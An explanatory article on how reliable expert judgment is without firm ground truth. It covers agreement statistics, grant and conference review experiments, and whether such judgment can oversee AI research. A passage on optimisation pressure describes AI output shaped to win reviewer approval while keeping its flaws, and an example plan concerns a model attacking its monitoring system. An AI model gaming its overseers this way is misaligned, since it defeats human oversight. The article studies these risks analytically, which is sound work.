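# How reliable expert judgment is where ground truth is weak, and whether it can oversee AI

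## What weak ground truth means and how judgment is measured without it

Expert judgment is the assessment of quality, merit or promise by people with training and experience in a field. Journal editors use it to choose which papers to print, and funding agencies use it to choose which research to fund. Investors, publishers and design teams rely on it too. All of them have to decide before the fact that would settle the decision exists, and sometimes it never will. AI developers train their systems partly on human verdicts about the systems' output, and some hope to give those systems research whose results nobody can quickly verify. Whether experts can guide and check such work depends on how good their judgment is when there is no known correct answer to compare it with. Psychologists and statisticians have spent most of a century working out how to measure that.

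*Ground truth* is a fact or outcome, independent of the judge, against which someone can check a judgment. It is *weak* when that fact or outcome is missing, comes long after the decision, is itself disputed, or is available only through a stand-in such as citations or sales.

### Three tasks and what could settle them

Ground truth is available when someone checks a mathematical proof. Every step either follows from what came before or does not, a second reader can check the same lines, and a proof-checking program can do the job without any mathematical intuition. Readers do miss errors, but an error remains in the proof for others to find, and whoever finds it can point to it and convince the rest.

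Scoring a grant application is different because nothing in the application makes any one score correct. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders, whose reviewers score applications from 1 (poor) to 7 (excellent). A funded project runs for years before anyone knows how it went, so the ground truth is delayed. Somebody then has to decide what counts as success, and a common choice is to count papers and citations, which are a proxy for it. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, note that grant review has no accepted gold standard, and that critics of citation counts think they miss novelty, rigour and potential. Bartoš and Martinková (2022), in *Assessing quality of selection procedures*, say the standard is missing because success lies too far off or people cannot agree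 on how to measure it. Many rejected projects also never happen, so nobody learns how they would have gone.

*TASTE*, a 2026 test of research judgment by Baig, Joren and Benton, had ten AI safety researchers choose between two research plans that an AI system wrote. One plan was to measure whether an AI model running inside a monitoring system can learn enough from the system's delays and other side effects to attack it more successfully. Someone could carry out both plans and compare the findings, but this would still leave open which finding matters more for the safety of systems that do not exist yet. The ground truth here is contested as well as delayed, because some of the researchers' disagreements came from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently, which no experiment will settle.

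Philosophy is the extreme case of weak ground truth. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) aimed to improve AI reasoning on what they call conceptual questions, such as whether utilitarianism is the best moral theory. Such questions have no ground truth that anyone can realistically access, even by waiting, and no widely accepted method for resolving them. Cooper and colleagues had experts rate individual arguments instead of conclusions, on the theory that people who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that a particular objection to it is good.

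In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) place tasks on a spectrum from the AI researcher Jan Leike. A *crisp task* has clear criteria of success, and experts reliably agree on which answers are correct. A *fuzzy task* has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about it. Some fuzzy tasks are easy. People hardly ever fail to recognise a bus in a photograph, although nobody can write down the full rule for doing it. On others, which Bowkis and colleagues call *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, human judgment errs systematically. They think alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, contains many of these.

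People who handle fuzzy tasks well have *taste*, meaning they can tell better work from worse without being able to state the full rule. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) uses the word this way, defining research taste as the intuition and good judgment that guide a researcher through open-ended decisions with no obvious route to an answer. Whether a particular expert has taste has to be tested, because reputation does not establish it. Testing matters more when the expert's verdict on AI output becomes an *oversight signal*, which people use to train a system, to select among its outputs, or to approve or reject them. A mistaken oversight signal can teach a system to repeat the mistake, whereas a mistaken grant score affects one project.

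### Agreement beyond chance

Without an answer key, the easiest thing to measure is whether judges agree. *Percent agreement* is the share of items on which two judges reach the same verdict. Suppose two referees read the same 100 manuscripts and each recommends 20. Both accept 8 and both reject 68, so they agree on 76. Most of that agreement is on rejections. Of the 20 papers one referee recommended, the other recommended only 8. Two referees who each chose 20 papers at random would still agree on about 68 of the 100, because both would reject most of them (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68).

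*Kappa* takes this luck out of the figure:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the two referees, kappa is (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25, so they are a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, found a mean kappa of 0.17, which is 17% of the way. They misread it as agreement on 17% more manuscripts than chance would produce. With the acceptance rates in the example, perfect agreement is 32 percentage points above chance, so a kappa of 0.17 means agreement on about 5 more manuscripts in 100.

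Kappa also depends on how common each verdict is. If the two referees had each accepted half the papers, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 76% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.52. So referees at a selective journal and a lenient one can agree equally often but have very different kappas. Choices between two plans are simpler because chance agreement is 50%. In the TASTE study, researchers at first agreed 53% of the time, a kappa of 0.06. When they had discussed the plans with a colleague and were strongly confident in their judgments, they agreed with researchers outside that conversation 68% of the time, a kappa of 0.36.

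### Reliability

In its basic form kappa counts a 5 against a 6 as just as much of a disagreement as a 1 against a 7. For scores on a scale, researchers therefore prefer the *intraclass correlation*, or ICC. Bartoš and Martinková start from a simple model in which each score is the item's underlying quality plus an error. The ICC is then a ratio of variances, variance being the square of the standard deviation:

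ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + variance of errors)

If the true quality of applications has a standard deviation of 0.6 points, and reviewers' errors have one of 0.9 points, the ICC is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.81), or 0.31. Differences between applications then account for 31% of the variance in scores, and everything else, such as who the reviewers were, how strict they are and what they had read just before, accounts for 69%. The ICC is also the correlation one would expect between two reviewers' scores for the same set of applications. Kappa and the ICC both measure *inter-rater reliability*, which is how consistently different judges rate the same items. Hesselberg and colleagues take 0.75 as the usual threshold for good reliability. Cicchetti and Sparrow called anything under 0.4 low, a convention that *Inter-rater reliability and convergent validity of F1000Prime peer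 review* (2014) repeats.

The ICC comes in several versions. Suppose one reviewer gives three applications 3, 4 and 5, and another gives them 5, 6 and 7. The second reviewer's scores are always two points higher, so the version that measures only consistency is 1, while the version that measures absolute agreement is 0.33. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) treats such a gap as a sign of systematic bias and recommends computing all the versions and comparing them. But the comparison detects only a bias that one judge has and another lacks. If both reviewers overrate applications from famous laboratories, the versions can be equal, and nothing in the scores will reveal the bias.

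*Test-retest reliability* is the consistency of one judge's verdicts on the same items at different times. If an editor rereads 50 manuscripts without her notes and repeats her verdict on 40 of them, her test-retest agreement is 80%. If she accepts half on both occasions, her kappa is 0.6. The interval between readings matters because she may remember her decisions after a week, and the field may have changed after three years. Qin, Nelson and colleagues (2018) report in *Assessing test–retest reliability of patient-reported outcome measures using intraclass correlation coefficients* that the US drug regulator lists the interval among its key considerations when it assesses patient questionnaires.

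Cooper and colleagues give one example of how large this unsteadiness can be. Their main rater reviewed most of her scores for a test set of 52 philosophical critiques before seeing the other raters' scores. Her first scores differed from the raters' eventual average by 0.123 on average, on a measure built from scales that run from 0 to 1. After her review, the difference was 0.077, so the review removed over a third of what would have looked like disagreement with her colleagues. She had AI ratings to check against, but she thought they helped little compared with simply looking again. The eventual average also includes her own final scores, which makes her look somewhat closer to the other raters than she was.

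None of these measures shows whether judges are right. That requires measuring *predictive validity*, the degree to which judgments forecast a later outcome, usually expressed as a correlation. Suppose a funder followed 200 proposals to the end, and 60 of the 100 with the higher scores succeeded, compared with 40 of the 100 with the lower scores. The correlation between scoring in the upper half and succeeding would be only 0.2, but many funders would pay for a 60% chance of success instead of a 40% chance. Weak ground truth affects predictive validity more than the other measures. When the outcome is delayed, researchers have to wait for it. When they use a proxy, they learn how well experts predict the proxy. When people disagree about what counts as success, researchers must first choose a definition, and the result holds only for people who share it.

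### What happens when only the winners are left

ICCs and validity correlations both depend on how much the judged items vary in quality. When the items vary less, both measures fall, even if the judges are just as good. This effect, called *range restriction*, is common throughout research on expert judgment because researchers can often study only accepted papers and funded grants.

Narrowing a pool to its best members can sharply lower the ICC even when reviewers' errors stay the same size. In a pool where quality and reviewers' errors each have a variance of 1, the ICC is 0.5. If quality follows a bell curve and only the best fifth by true quality remain, the variance in quality drops to about 0.22. The variance of the errors is still 1, so the ICC falls to 0.22 / 1.22, or 0.18.

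Validity suffers in a similar way. If scores correlate at r with a later outcome across all applicants, and the scores of the selected group have a standard deviation that is only a fraction u of the original, the correlation within that group is

r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Suppose review scores correlate with outcomes at r = 0.5 across all proposals, and only the top-scoring fifth are funded. The standard deviation of scores among funded projects is then about 0.47 times that among all proposals (u = 0.47), and the correlation falls to 0.26. A researcher who had data only on funded projects would conclude that review predicts outcomes about half as well as it does.

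Erosheva and colleagues wrote their paper in response to a mock review of 25 grant proposals that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had already funded. Another team had collected 83 new ratings of these proposals and estimated the reliability of the ratings at exactly zero, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.14. Other writers then cited the result as evidence that peer review is completely arbitrary. Erosheva and colleagues analyzed data covering the complete range of submissions, with 2,076 applications to the NIH and 72 reviewed by the American Institute of Biological Sciences, and found reliabilities above 0.6 in both sets. When they kept only the top proposals from the same data, estimates of zero became quite likely, more so than when they kept only the bottom ones. They also showed that with few reviewers per proposal, the estimate can be zero even when the true reliability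 is higher.

The Norwegian data also show that reviewers can disagree less and still have a lower ICC. The Foundation Dam, a health charity, had the smallest disagreements of the four funders. Its reviewers strayed from an application's mean score by 0.54 points on average, compared with 1.00 at the Kavli Trust. Yet Dam's single-review ICC was 0.18, the lowest of the four, while Kavli's was 0.26. Dam's scores had a standard deviation of only 0.84, against Kavli's 1.64, so even small disagreements obscured the differences between applications.

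A low ICC in a narrow pool can still matter, although Erosheva and colleagues recommend against computing one there. Hesselberg and colleagues argue that if another set of reviewers would have reversed the decision, the process is unreliable whatever the cause. Both positions seem right, but for different purposes. A funder who wants to know whether its reviewers can tell good science from bad needs the full pool. An applicant in the top fifth who wants to know whether the outcome depended on which reviewers were assigned should look at the narrow pool, because the close calls happen there.

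### What averaging buys

If judges' errors are independent, they partly cancel in an average. The *Spearman-Brown formula* gives the reliability of the mean of k ratings when a single rating has reliability ρ:

reliability of the mean = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Turned around, it tells how many judges one needs. Reaching 0.75 takes 3(1 − ρ)/ρ of them. For ρ = 0.34, which is roughly what Bornmann and colleagues found for journal referees when they pooled the published studies, this is 5.8, so six referees. For ρ = 0.17, the bottom of the range that Hesselberg and colleagues cite for early reviews at the US National Science Foundation, it is 14.6, so fifteen. (This 0.17 is an ICC; that the mean kappa above has the same value is a coincidence.)

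| Reliability of one rating | Mean of 3 | Mean of 5 | Mean of 10 | Judges needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 15 |
| 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 6 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 3 |

The table also shows why published figures can seem to contradict each other. Hesselberg and colleagues describe reliability at the four funders as moderate, between 0.50 and 0.65, but those figures are for averages over some three to five reviewers. A single review at the same funders had an ICC between 0.18 and 0.29. The figures above 0.6 from Erosheva and colleagues are probably for averages too, since both American pools had about three reviewers per application, and the mean of three ratings has a reliability of 0.61 when each rating has a reliability of 0.34. Comparing two studies therefore requires knowing which kind of number each one reports.

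Bartoš and Martinková found a way to convert reliability into an error rate. In their model, the share of selected applicants who do not belong among the best depends only on the reliability of the final score and the proportion selected. For a funder that supports the top-scoring fifth of its applications, their formula implies that a single reviewer with a reliability of 0.34 would give about 49% of the grants to applications that truly belong in the top fifth, compared with 20% under a lottery. With three such reviewers, the figure would rise to about 63%. At the "good" reliability of 0.75, it would be about 71%, so more than a quarter of the grants would still go to the wrong applications. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that reviewers' shared opinion of an application equals its real quality.

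### The ceiling on prediction

Unreliable judgments cannot predict outcomes very well, because the random error in a score does not correlate with the outcome. The correlation between a rating and any outcome cannot exceed the square root of the rating's reliability. This ceiling is about 0.58 for a single rating with reliability 0.34, and 0.41 for one with reliability 0.17. Averaging raises it, so the mean of five ratings with reliability 0.34 each could correlate with an outcome at up to 0.85. If the outcome measure is also noisy, as citation counts surely are, the ceiling is lower.

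Reviewers' low reliability also limits how closely any outside measure, such as a citation count or a language model's score, can match their judgments. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) applies this limit to attempts to replace or supplement reviewers. Even a model that scored every proposal's true quality perfectly would correlate with a single reviewer at no more than 0.58, because the reviewer's own scores contain errors.

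However, this ceiling applies only if judges' errors are independent of one another and of the outcome. Suppose a project's success depends equally on the soundness of its statistics and its biology, which vary independently. A statistician scores the statistics and a biologist scores the biology. Their scores do not correlate, so reliability is zero, and the formula would put the ceiling on prediction at zero. Yet each score correlates with success at 0.71, and the two together predict it perfectly. The scores differ because the judges assessed different qualities, not because either made an error. Erosheva and colleagues note that editors and programme officers may deliberately seek reviewers with different expertise, which can lower reliability and improve the decision. A low ICC is therefore a reason for concern, but how much depends on whether the judges were trying to assess the same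 thing.

### Noise and shared bias

Errors that judges have in common break the condition from the other side, and they do more damage because they are invisible. The simplest case has two judges and a stack of yes-or-no questions, half with the answer yes. Each judge is right with probability p, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

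At p = 0.8 this gives 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. So the 68% agreement among the confident researchers in the TASTE study fits a picture in which each picks the better plan 80% of the time, which would be impressive on so fuzzy a task. (It fits p = 0.2 just as well. Agreement alone cannot tell two good judges from two who are reliably wrong.)

The two researchers could instead share an idea of what a good plan looks like, perhaps a preference for ambitious framing, which each applies correctly 80% of the time, with independent slips. They would still agree on 68% of pairs. But if the plan that fits their idea were the better one in only 60% of pairs, each researcher's accuracy would fall from 80% to 56%, not far above a coin toss. She would be right when the better plan fits the idea and she applies it correctly, or when the better plan doesn't fit and she slips, which gives 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2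 = 0.56.

The first kind of error is *noise*, variation between judgments of the same item, which averaging over independent judges reduces. The other is *shared bias*, an error that judges have in common, which averaging doesn't remove. Bowkis and colleagues give the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed light waves needed to travel through, as an example of a whole field sharing an error. A survey of experts in 1880 would have found excellent inter-rater reliability on this question, even though the accepted view was wrong. Physicists gave up the idea only after the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905.

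A shared bias can also inflate an ICC. Suppose real quality accounts for 17% of the variance in a set of scores, a bias common to all the judges for another 17%, and noise for the rest. The ICC is 0.34 because it counts agreement about the bias as well as agreement about quality. A single score correlates with real quality at only 0.41, well below the maximum of 0.58 that an ICC of 0.34 allows. Averaging over more judges reduces the noise but not the bias, so the average of infinitely many judges would be perfectly reliable but would correlate with quality at only 0.71.

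One can put a number on what shared errors cost. When k judges' errors each have the same variance and every pair of errors correlates at r, the variance of the average error is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k times that of a single judge. With independent errors it would be 1/k. So k judges with correlated errors do only as much good as a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

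With r = 0.3, ten judges are worth 10 / 3.7, or 2.7, independent judges. Fifty are worth 3.2, and no panel can exceed 1/r, which is 3.3. A funder that doubled its panel from ten to twenty reviewers would gain the equivalent of about 0.3 independent reviewers.

This formula has the same denominator as Spearman-Brown, but it uses a different correlation. In Spearman-Brown, ρ is the correlation between judges' *ratings*, and a high value is good, whereas r in the formula for effective judges is the correlation between their *errors*, and a high value is bad. Someone who has only the ratings can calculate ρ but cannot tell how much of it comes from quality that all the judges recognise and how much from a mistake they all make. Further statistics on the same ratings will not separate the two, however large the sample. Separating them requires an eventual outcome or test items whose answer somebody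 already knows. For research on AI oversight, Bowkis and colleagues suggest drawing such items from tasks that are easy for a specialist and hard for everyone else, and from finished research projects whose results the AI system has not seen.

Agreement is even harder to interpret when reviewers talk before they score, because discussion usually brings their scores closer together. Hesselberg and colleagues warn that this can reflect deference to a senior colleague or anchoring on whoever spoke first. In that case, the discussion has turned independent errors into shared ones, and the higher agreement means less than it seems to. But agreement can also rise because someone pointed out that a colleague had misread the material.

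People who build tests for AI systems know about this problem and mostly have to accept it. For the tasks that are hardest to verify, Anthropic, the company where the TASTE study originated, treats human judgment as the ground truth because nothing else is available, and looks for cases on which people agree. Accordingly, when Baig and colleagues report that expert researchers had 77% "accuracy" on their test, they mean that some experts matched the confident judgments of others 77% of the time. That figure would be the same if all the experts were wrong together, as the aether theorists were.

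### Three questions for any panel of experts

Different measurements of judgment address different questions, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the others. Kappa and the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) measure whether judges agree, and require only two people rating the same set of items. Measuring how well judges predict outcomes requires data on those outcomes, or at least a defensible proxy, preferably for the rejected items as well.

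Nearly every figure for agreement or validity comes from work by people who were mainly trying to do it well, so neither measure shows whether judgment holds up when someone is trying to satisfy the judge. *Optimisation pressure* is the degree to which someone has selected or trained output to score well with a particular judge, and it changes which errors the judge sees. Suppose a reviewer approves every sound plan and catches nine out of ten flawed ones. Given 80 sound plans and 20 flawed ones, she approves 82, of which 2 are flawed. Suppose someone then reworks each rejected plan, keeping the flaw and changing only how it looks, until she approves it. She ends up approving all 100 plans, 20 of them flawed, although she is still as good at catching ordinary flaws as before. Bowkis and colleagues expect training on human approval to have a similar effect on AI research output, concentrating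 its mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

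## Peer review of papers

In peer review, other researchers in a paper's field assess it before a journal or conference accepts it. At a journal, the paper first goes to an editor, who can reject it without consulting anyone else (a *desk rejection*). According to *Checkability and the Editorial Gate*, a critique of editors' discretion, editors often base desk rejections on the title, the abstract and a brief look at the rest, and some journals desk-reject most submissions. The remaining papers go to a few outside referees, who write reports and recommend acceptance, revision or rejection. The editor then decides, and can overrule them.

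In *Peer review and gatekeeping* (2014), Theodora Bloom, an executive editor at the medical journal *The BMJ*, separates two tasks that people tend to treat as one. The first is technical assessment, which means judging whether the authors did the work properly and whether it supports their conclusions. The second is selecting papers that are interesting or important enough for a particular journal. Bloom admits that editors often consult the same referees about both. Technical assessment has the stronger ground truth, because a flaw in a trial's design can be found in the manuscript, whereas a paper's importance depends on what happens later and on who is asked.

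In machine learning, the most prestigious venues are conferences that review thousands of full papers at once. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, describe how they ran one of the largest, NeurIPS, in 2021. Its 9,122 submissions went to more than 8,000 unpaid reviewers, who did not see the authors' names. Nearly every paper got at least three reviews. Each reviewer wrote an assessment and scored the paper from 1 to 10, where 5 meant marginally below the acceptance threshold and 6 marginally above it. Reviewers also rated their own confidence from 1 to 5. Authors had a week to reply before the reviewers discussed the paper. An *area chair*, a researcher responsible for about a dozen papers, then recommended a decision. Senior area chairs compared decisions across area chairs, and the four program chairs made the final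 decisions. They accepted 2,334 papers, about a quarter.

Decisions follow the scores closely, although no rule requires it. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) studied nine years of public reviews from ICLR, another large machine learning conference. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, a simple model that used little more than the average and spread of the scores identified the accepted one about 93% of the time. The reliability of the decisions therefore depends heavily on that of the scores.

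### Agreement between referees

Bornmann and colleagues pooled 48 studies of journal referees, covering 19,443 manuscripts, in a meta-analysis and found a mean ICC of 0.34 and a mean kappa of 0.17. Results varied between studies far more than chance would explain, and reliability was lower in studies that covered more manuscripts. When they gave large studies much more weight, the mean ICC fell to 0.23.

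Publication bias would produce this pattern. A small study that finds low agreement may have no statistically significant result to report and may never be published, while a large study can report low agreement as a solid finding. Bornmann and colleagues conclude that readers should trust studies that find high reliability less than those that find low reliability. However, the method behind the 0.23 assumes that all journals share one true reliability, which the data contradict, so 0.23 can't simply be taken as the corrected figure. Both figures are also slightly too low because Bornmann and colleagues squared nine of the 44 coefficients before comparing them with ICCs. Those nine were plain correlations between referees, which are already on the same scale as an ICC. A single referee's reliability at a typical journal is probably between 0.2 and 0.35.

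### Two committees for the same papers

An editor bases a decision on several reports, so the reliability of one referee does not show how reliable the decision is. Measuring that requires putting the same paper through the whole review process twice. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes an experiment that Cortes and Lawrence ran as program chairs of NeurIPS in 2014. They split the reviewers at random into two groups, divided the area chairs by hand so that both groups covered all the specialties, and sent about a tenth of the submissions to both. The committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 25.9%. This was close to the forecasts of 25% by Cortes, 20% by Lawrence, and a median of around 30% on a public prediction site. The low consistency still surprised the research community, which was most concerned that a rerun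 would have replaced about half of the accepted papers, since the second committee rejected 21 of the 43 papers that the first accepted.

Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. They did not tell the committees that a paper had a duplicate, and they told its authors only just before releasing the reviews. These were the outcomes:

| | Committee B accepts | Committee B does not accept | Total |
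|---|---|---|---|
| Committee A accepts | 99 | 107 | 206 |
| Committee A does not accept | 96 | 580 | 676 |
| Total | 195 | 687 | 882 |

The committees split on 107 + 96 = 203 papers, which is 23.0% of 882. But the two lists of accepted papers had only 206 + 195 = 401 places between them, and every split paper took up one of those places. So 203 of the 401 places, or 50.6%, went to papers that the other committee had turned down. The 580 papers that neither committee accepted make the disagreement rate look small, but they have no effect on how much the two lists differ. In general,

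share of accepted papers replaced = disagreement rate / (2 × acceptance rate)

which here gives 0.230 / (2 × 0.227), or about 0.51. The 580 include 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews, and on which the committees could not disagree. Huang leaves these out and gets a disagreement rate of 26.6%, while the share of accepted papers replaced stays at 50.6%.

Two committees choosing at random at the same acceptance rate would have disagreed on 35.1% of the papers, and each would have rejected 77% of those the other accepted. Beygelzimer and colleagues describe the actual result as a 35% improvement over chance, equivalent to a kappa of 0.35. This is about double the mean kappa for pairs of journal referees, as one would hope, since committees pool several reviews and discuss them.

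Not every split was a real difference of opinion. Area chairs could mark a decision as one that might reasonably move up or down a step. Counting the borderline cases among the 203 splits as agreement lowers the disagreement rate to 16.0%. Beygelzimer and colleagues also showed chairs the other committee's reviews and asked for their view. In 48% of the answers the chair called the paper borderline, in 45% the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7% the chair conceded that the other committee was right. Some splits arose because one committee noticed an incorrect proof or closely related earlier work that the other missed. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions.

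One flaw in the experiment may have affected the results. Authors knew they had two chances of acceptance, and for 50 papers they replied only to the more favourable set of reviews. This may be why committees accepted only 22.7% of the duplicated papers, compared with 25.8% of the others.

### The effect of being more selective

Conferences often gain prestige by accepting fewer papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues used the area chairs' marks and which papers were chosen for talks and other special attention to work out what would have happened at other acceptance rates.

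| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Committees disagree | Accepted papers replaced | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those chosen for talks or spotlights | 3.1% | 5.4% | 89% | 0.08 |
| All but the weakest acceptances | 16.0% | 20.3% | 63% | 0.25 |
| Actual decisions | 22.7% | 23.0% | 51% | 0.35 |
| Also the strongest rejections | 34.4% | 29.4% | 43% | 0.35 |

As the conference becomes more selective, the disagreement rate falls but the accepted list becomes more arbitrary. The committees chose 29 and 25 papers for talks or spotlights and agreed on 3, compared with about one expected by chance. They disagreed on 48 papers, or 5.4% of the 882. (Beygelzimer and colleagues print 5.8%, which does not match their own counts.) The chairs chose these papers partly for their appeal to a broad audience, so the comparison exaggerates how much of the arbitrariness comes from selectivity itself.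 The second row does not have that problem and shows the same pattern. Relaxing selectivity to accept a third of the papers would have left kappa unchanged. A prize or a highlighted talk is therefore weaker evidence of what a second committee would think than its rarity suggests.

### Resubmitting published papers

Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci resubmitted 12 published articles to the journals that had printed them 18 to 32 months before, as they reported in *Peer-Review Practices of Psychological Journals* (1982). The articles were by researchers at prestigious American psychology departments, and each came from a different leading journal. Peters and Ceci replaced the names and institutions with invented ones, such as the Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential. Only three of the 38 editors and reviewers recognised an article. Nine articles went through review undetected, and the journals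 rejected eight of them, often for "serious methodological flaws".

Many readers concluded that reviewers had favoured famous institutions the first time. Critics pointed out that Peters and Ceci had no control group of comparable articles resubmitted under prestigious names, so they could not separate prejudice from ordinary inconsistency. The sample was also tiny, and work that had been new two years earlier may have seemed dated even to reviewers who did not recognise it. Others objected to deceiving editors and unpaid reviewers.

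The objection about inconsistency is strong. The journals rejected about 80% of submissions. If their decisions had been only as consistent as the mean kappa of 0.17 for pairs of referees, an article they had accepted once would have had about a 34% chance of being accepted again. The chance of their rejecting at least eight of nine such articles would then have been about 14%. If they had been as consistent as NeurIPS, where about half of the accepted papers would get in again, that chance would have been 2%. Either bias against unknown institutions or noisy reviewing could therefore have produced the result.

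### Recent conferences

ICLR publishes its reviews, so researchers can track how much reviewers agree from year to year. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, looked at the scores reviewers gave before any discussion. The correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same paper was 0.245 at the 2023 conference, 0.204 in 2024 and 0.193 in 2025. For the 2027 conference, reviewed in autumn 2026, it was 0.156. Over the same period, the number of reviewed papers rose from 4,833 to 40,458. Part of the latest drop came from the conference reducing the number of possible scores from six to four.

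Between 2023 and 2025, scores became less reliable at distinguishing papers because the variance between papers fell from 0.73 to 0.49. Reviewers gave fewer high scores, and more papers bunched around the acceptance threshold. This has the same effect as range restriction, although nobody had preselected the papers. The variance among scores for the same paper also fell slightly, from 2.27 to 2.05, so the scores do not suggest that overwork had made reviewers more erratic. Arbuzov and colleagues cannot tell whether the new submissions were mostly middling or reviewers had become reluctant to call a paper a clear accept.

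They also simulated the conference with each year's level of agreement, number of reviews and scale, accepting the top 32% every time. A rerun would have accepted 56% of the same papers in 2023 and 47% in 2027. More reviewing would not help much. To bring the number of reviews per paper back up to its 2026 level, researchers would have to spend roughly 50 extra working years on the 2027 conference, and the share of accepted papers that truly ranked in the top 32% would rise only from 58.5% to 60.8%. True rank here is based on the average opinion of a large number of independent reviewers, so the simulation cannot detect errors that reviewers share.

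By contrast, Huang found no clear trend from 2017 to 2025 in the scores after discussion, and estimated that two committees would have disagreed on 20% to 25% of ICLR papers. Discussion makes reviewers agree much more. Arbuzov and colleagues found that in 2025, among papers that stayed in the process, the correlation between two reviews rose from 0.15 to 0.33. Reviewers raised 30% of the scores and lowered 1.5%, and those who had scored a paper well below the other reviewers were the most likely to change their scores.

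At NeurIPS in 2021, discussion hardly brought separate committees closer together. The correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575 when the initial reviews came out and 0.586 at the end. If discussion mainly corrected mistakes, the scores should have converged more. The agreement reviewers gain by talking seems to be mostly with the people they talked to. Some discussions do turn up a real error, but apparently too few to bring two committees together.

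This also means that scores from a single committee make reviewers look more reliable than they are. Cortes and Lawrence estimated from the 2014 scores that, after correcting for how strict each reviewer was, half of the variance was common to all reviewers. If so, the averages of two groups of three reviewers should correlate at 0.75, but they correlated at 0.55. That implies a reliability of only about 0.29 for one reviewer. Huang makes the same calculation for 2021 and gets 0.26 if each committee had four reviewers, or 0.32 if it had three. Huang's own method, which uses scores from one committee per paper, also underestimated disagreement when he tested it against the 2021 experiment. It predicted 21.9% disagreement with four reviewers, but the real figure was 26.6%.

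Other recent measurements are consistent with this. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that when one reviewer preferred one paper to another, an independent reviewer had the same preference 61.0% of the time. Chance is 50%, and if scores follow a bell curve, 61% corresponds to a correlation of 0.34 between single reviews. *DeepInstructor* (2026), which describes an AI system that evaluates research ideas, reports that across 112,001 pairs of ICLR reviewers, the two scores were the same 34% of the time and four or more points apart 20% of the time. Those percentages are hard to interpret without a chance baseline, because most scores fall in the middle of the scale.

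Reviewers seem to have some idea of when to trust themselves. *Paper Quality Assessment based on Individual Wisdom Metrics from Open Peer Review* (2025) examined ICLR 2023 and found that the correlation between reviewers rose from 0.24 among those who rated their confidence at 2 to 0.49 among those who rated it at 5. Only 10% of reviewers were that confident. Arbuzov and colleagues found that the advantage had shrunk by 2025, as papers bunched together and even confident reviewers had less to tell them apart. (Not all of these judgments are purely human. Huang cites an estimate that AI tools had substantially modified 10.6% of the text in ICLR 2024 reviews.)

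### Scores and later citations

Even perfectly consistent committees could choose the wrong papers. Cortes and Lawrence argue that when reviewers make mistakes, inconsistent mistakes are preferable, because consistent ones would shut out the same kind of paper every time.

Cortes and Lawrence counted citations seven years later to test whether the 2014 review scores had predicted them. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between average score and the logarithm of citations was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they traced, out of 1,264, it was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

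Range restriction makes that contrast less striking. Suppose scores correlated with citations at 0.30 across all submissions and the conference accepted the top quarter. The correlation would then be about 0.22 among rejected papers and 0.15 among accepted ones, because the accepted papers' scores span a narrower range. The actual correlation among accepted papers was 0.05, only about two standard errors below 0.15. Reviewers may well be worse at ranking strong papers than weak ones, but these data are only modest evidence for it.

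Siler, Lee and Bero (2015), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three elite medical journals, 808 of which were eventually published somewhere. Among both accepted and rejected papers, those with lower referee scores later drew fewer citations. Papers that editors rejected without sending them to referees drew fewer citations than those they rejected after review. Editors and referees could therefore predict citations to some extent, but the journals rejected the 14 most cited papers, 12 of them without review.

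Those 14 papers became the best-known part of the study, and Siler and colleagues suggest that peer review may be ill-suited to recognising exceptional work. But the journals published only about 6% of the manuscripts, and choosing that 6% at random would still have missed all 14 about four times in ten. The finding therefore doesn't show that editors were good at spotting future highly cited papers, or that they were biased against them. The hundreds of ordinary papers provide stronger evidence, because those with higher scores tended to receive more citations.

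The relationship is closer in economics journals. *What Do Editors Maximize?* (Card and DellaVigna, 2020) matched submissions at four leading journals to their later citations. Referees' recommendations strongly predicted citations, and editors followed the recommendations closely. But among papers with the same recommendations, those by authors who had already published a lot received more citations. This could be because referees hold well-known authors to a higher standard or because other economists cite them more than their work deserves, and citation counts alone cannot distinguish the two.

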